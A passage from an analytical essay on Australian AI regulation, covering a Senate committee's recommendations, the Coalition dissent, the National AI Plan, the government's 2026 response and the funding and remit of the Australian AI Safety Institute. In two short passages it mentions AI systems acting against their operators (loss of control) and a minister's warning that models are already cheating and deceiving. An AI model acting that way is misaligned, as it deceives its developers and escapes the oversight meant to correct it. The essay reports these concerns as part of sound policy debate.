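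The committee gave Google a list of 28 Google products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data, and referred the senators to its privacy policy. Evasive answers like this from developers probably did more to prompt recommendation 3 than any warning about catastrophe.

In its conclusions, the committee wrote that frontier models might be able to design chemical weapons, and it called the prevention of catastrophic uses a "key consideration" in regulating AI. It agreed with Pour on this point, but the chapter does not cite Pour or Harmony Intelligence. The report's appendices list both among the submissions, witnesses and written answers. The committee cited Sadler's evidence when it noted the calls for an AI safety institute. It named Australians for AI Safety, Peter Slattery and the technology company Infosys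 among others who wanted a body to oversee AI.

Several participants had also asked for audits. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI researchers, proposed a national audit body that would hold companies to their own statements about their products. The group thought this was more realistic than regulating an industry based largely overseas. Good Ancestors cited a University of Queensland survey in which compulsory audits before release were the public's second most popular priority.

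In its 13 recommendations, the committee proposed neither an audit body of this kind nor a safety institute, and it did not explain why. The only new body it endorsed, in recommendation 12, would monitor automated decisions in government services.

### Pocock and the Coalition senators

Pocock supported all the committee's recommendations but wanted some of them to go "further, faster". In separate comments, he called on the government to introduce a bill for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. He supported his call for the centre with a quotation from Sadler rather than Pour. But he had also asked the two witnesses for joint written advice on an institute, so if Harmony Intelligence changed anyone's recommendations, they were most likely his.

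In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with the majority about an AI Act. They regarded it as a "last resort" for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill, though they did not oppose it in principle. They feared it would reduce productivity when growth was already weak. They also thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough.

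Their objection to the list works less well for general-purpose models than for hiring software, which has a purpose officials can compare with a principle.

McGrath and Reynolds answered the majority's recommendations one by one and so did not discuss an institute. They accused the government of "complete inaction" on AI policy. This was an exaggeration, since the government had strengthened the criminal law on sexual deepfakes that August, though it had not yet introduced a bill for the guardrails.

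### From guardrails back to existing laws

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention mandatory guardrails. Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" would remain the foundation for regulating AI. Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, and the government would add targeted laws where it found a need.

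This was less than option 1, the weakest of the department's three proposals, which would have written the guardrails into existing laws. The government had accepted in January 2024 that existing regulation was inadequate, and that September the department had called it "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. The government did not explain in the safety chapter why it now viewed existing regulation more favourably.

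The government defended the new approach as flexible and practical, and said it would use regulators' existing expertise. It promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation.

The defence is reasonable for many uses of AI. Australia's medicines regulator, for example, already oversees AI in medical devices and knows more about such devices than a new AI regulator would. But an overseas developer's unreleased language model does not clearly fall under any existing regulator. The plan gave the developer no new duty to test that model for dangerous abilities or to show anyone in Australia the results. Guardrails 4 and 9 would have created those duties.

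American pressure may have made an AI Act less attractive. In March 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, complained to Donald Trump's administration about measures including Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI models. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* described the complaint and argued that an institute could protect Australian interests without the same political risk.

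This helps explain how a government could find an institute easier to support than a law, but it does not show that the complaint decided the matter. Australian business groups and the Productivity Commission had objected to parts of the guardrails for their own reasons.

### The formal response

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and neither accepted nor rejected the ones on AI safety individually. The practical results were clearer:

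| Recommendation | Result in the response |
|---|---|
| Pass a dedicated AI law (committee, 1) | Existing laws remain the foundation |
| Define high-risk AI by principles and examples (committee, 2) | No definition |
| List general-purpose models as high-risk (committee, 3) | No listing, but an institute will test frontier models |
| Increase support for Australian AI capability (committee, 4) | A list of existing grants and a new funding round |
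| Introduce a bill for mandatory guardrails (Pocock, 1) | No bill |
| Fund a national AI safety centre (Pocock, 3) | Funding for an AI safety institute |

Much of the government's discussion of safety was about familiar harms, such as sexual deepfakes, online stalking tools, and threats to privacy and copyright. It also addressed some of the dangers on Harmony Intelligence's list, including election manipulation. The Department of Home Affairs expected AI to worsen existing national security risks and possibly create new ones, and was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. An official taskforce had concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of the 2025 federal election.

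The government said its crisis management framework would cover AI incidents, but did not discuss how it would respond to a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of its operators.

The software engineer Hunter Jay had also asked the committee for an institute. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay was "very glad" to see one, but was disappointed overall and thought the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk. The government's promise to test frontier models answers part of this criticism, but its response barely explains why anyone might consider those models catastrophic.

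### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government had announced the institute in November 2025, shortly before it released the plan. It gave the institute two kinds of work:

- **Upstream risks** come from a model's abilities and from how its developer builds and trains it. The institute might test whether a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power station, for example.
- **Downstream harms** are what happens to people when someone uses an AI system. If an AI product was misleading customers, the institute might help the consumer regulator to understand how.

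The distinction resembles the one McCalman and colleagues draw between development risk and application risk. Pour and Sadler were mainly concerned with the upstream work, so the job the government gave the institute was broader than the one Sadler had proposed.

The Australian Government stated that the institute "will not be a regulator", and neither the plan's safety chapter nor the response describes a power to demand access to a model or delay its release. The institute therefore needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

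Pour's statement in August 2024 asked for an institute and did not mention regulatory powers, so the government met that request. Two months later, Pour asked for evaluations and audits to become mandatory "on some level", but the government did not make them mandatory.

The budget is small, averaging about $7.5 million a year over four years. The plan put the four-year cost at $29.9 million, and the response put it at $29.8 million from 2025–26, followed by $7.9 million a year. By AAP's figures, the British institute receives about 16 times as much ($120 million a year) and the Canadian one about a third more ($10 million). The British figure must be a conversion from pounds. The Canadian figure may be in Canadian dollars, but they are close in value to Australian dollars, so the comparison hardly changes.

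Australia has about two-thirds of Canada's population, so the two countries spend similar amounts per person on their institutes. This comparison makes Australia's budget look larger than it is in practice, because testing a frontier model costs as much in Canberra as in London. Sadler wanted an institute like Britain's, but the government funded one closer to Canada's. With this budget, the institute will probably have to share work with its foreign counterparts or focus on a few dangers.

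The funding is at least permanent, as Pocock wanted. The Australian Senate noted that the government had already promised a permanent advisory body in the 2024–25 Budget to continue the work of its temporary expert group. But that body's role was to advise on regulation and AI capability, and did not include testing models.

In a speech in July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, gave the most detailed public account so far of what the institute would do. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Kimberlee Weatherall, 2026) reports that he called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Pour had given a similar warning in 2024 about the next generation of models.

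Weatherall welcomed the change but argued that Australia needed to be more ambitious. Charlton's warning supports that argument, because a small advisory body seems a modest precaution if models are already deceiving the people who build them.

The government's best reply is that the institute will identify the problem, and Parliament can then pass a law to address it. This would avoid writing immature testing methods into law, but it works only if developers give the institute early access to their models and Parliament then acts quickly. The government first consulted on AI regulation in June 2023, and when it responded to the committee nearly three years later, Australia still had no dedicated AI law. Parliament has since created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where supporters of an AI Act can make their case.

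### Support for Australian companies

Pour also complained that Australian businesses and researchers received far too little government support. The Senate committee wanted support to keep growing, especially in fields where Australia already had an advantage. In reply, the government pointed to $362 million in research grants and a $1 billion allocation for critical technologies, including AI, in its National Reconstruction Fund. It also announced an "AI Accelerator", with funding rounds in 2026 and 2027 for partnerships between businesses and researchers.

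The government named AI evaluation as one of the fields in which Australian researchers have leading capabilities, which matches Pour's view of local skills. But none of the programmes it listed is specifically for companies that test AI models, and it did not endorse the idea that an institute would create a powerful export industry. It said the institute would consult business and publish research to inform industry, but did not commit to buying tests from Australian firms.

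By then Harmony Intelligence had moved into cyber defence. It announced new funding in March 2025 and made the move that year, before Australia had an institute that could have become a customer. The new business was close to its earlier work on cyber risks, but the change left the company with less to gain from the institute than it might have expected in 2024.

### How much influence the company had

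The government now agrees with Pour that Australia should have an institute that tests frontier models, and that Australians are good at this kind of work, but it is much harder to show that Pour persuaded the government.

Australia would probably have created an institute without Harmony Intelligence's evidence. It had made its Seoul commitment three months before the hearing, and Good Ancestors, Microsoft and the experts behind the Australians for AI Safety letter also supported an institute.

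If the company influenced the government's decision to set up the institute, it most plausibly did so through Pocock's recommendation for a safety centre. The government listed that recommendation among those its response addressed. But it had announced the institute more than four months before the response, so the response doesn't show that the recommendation led to the decision.

The evidence of a technical contribution is stronger. The department publicly named Harmony Intelligence as a source of expertise for Australia's part in an international testing exercise, and the institute's tasks now include joint testing with other countries.
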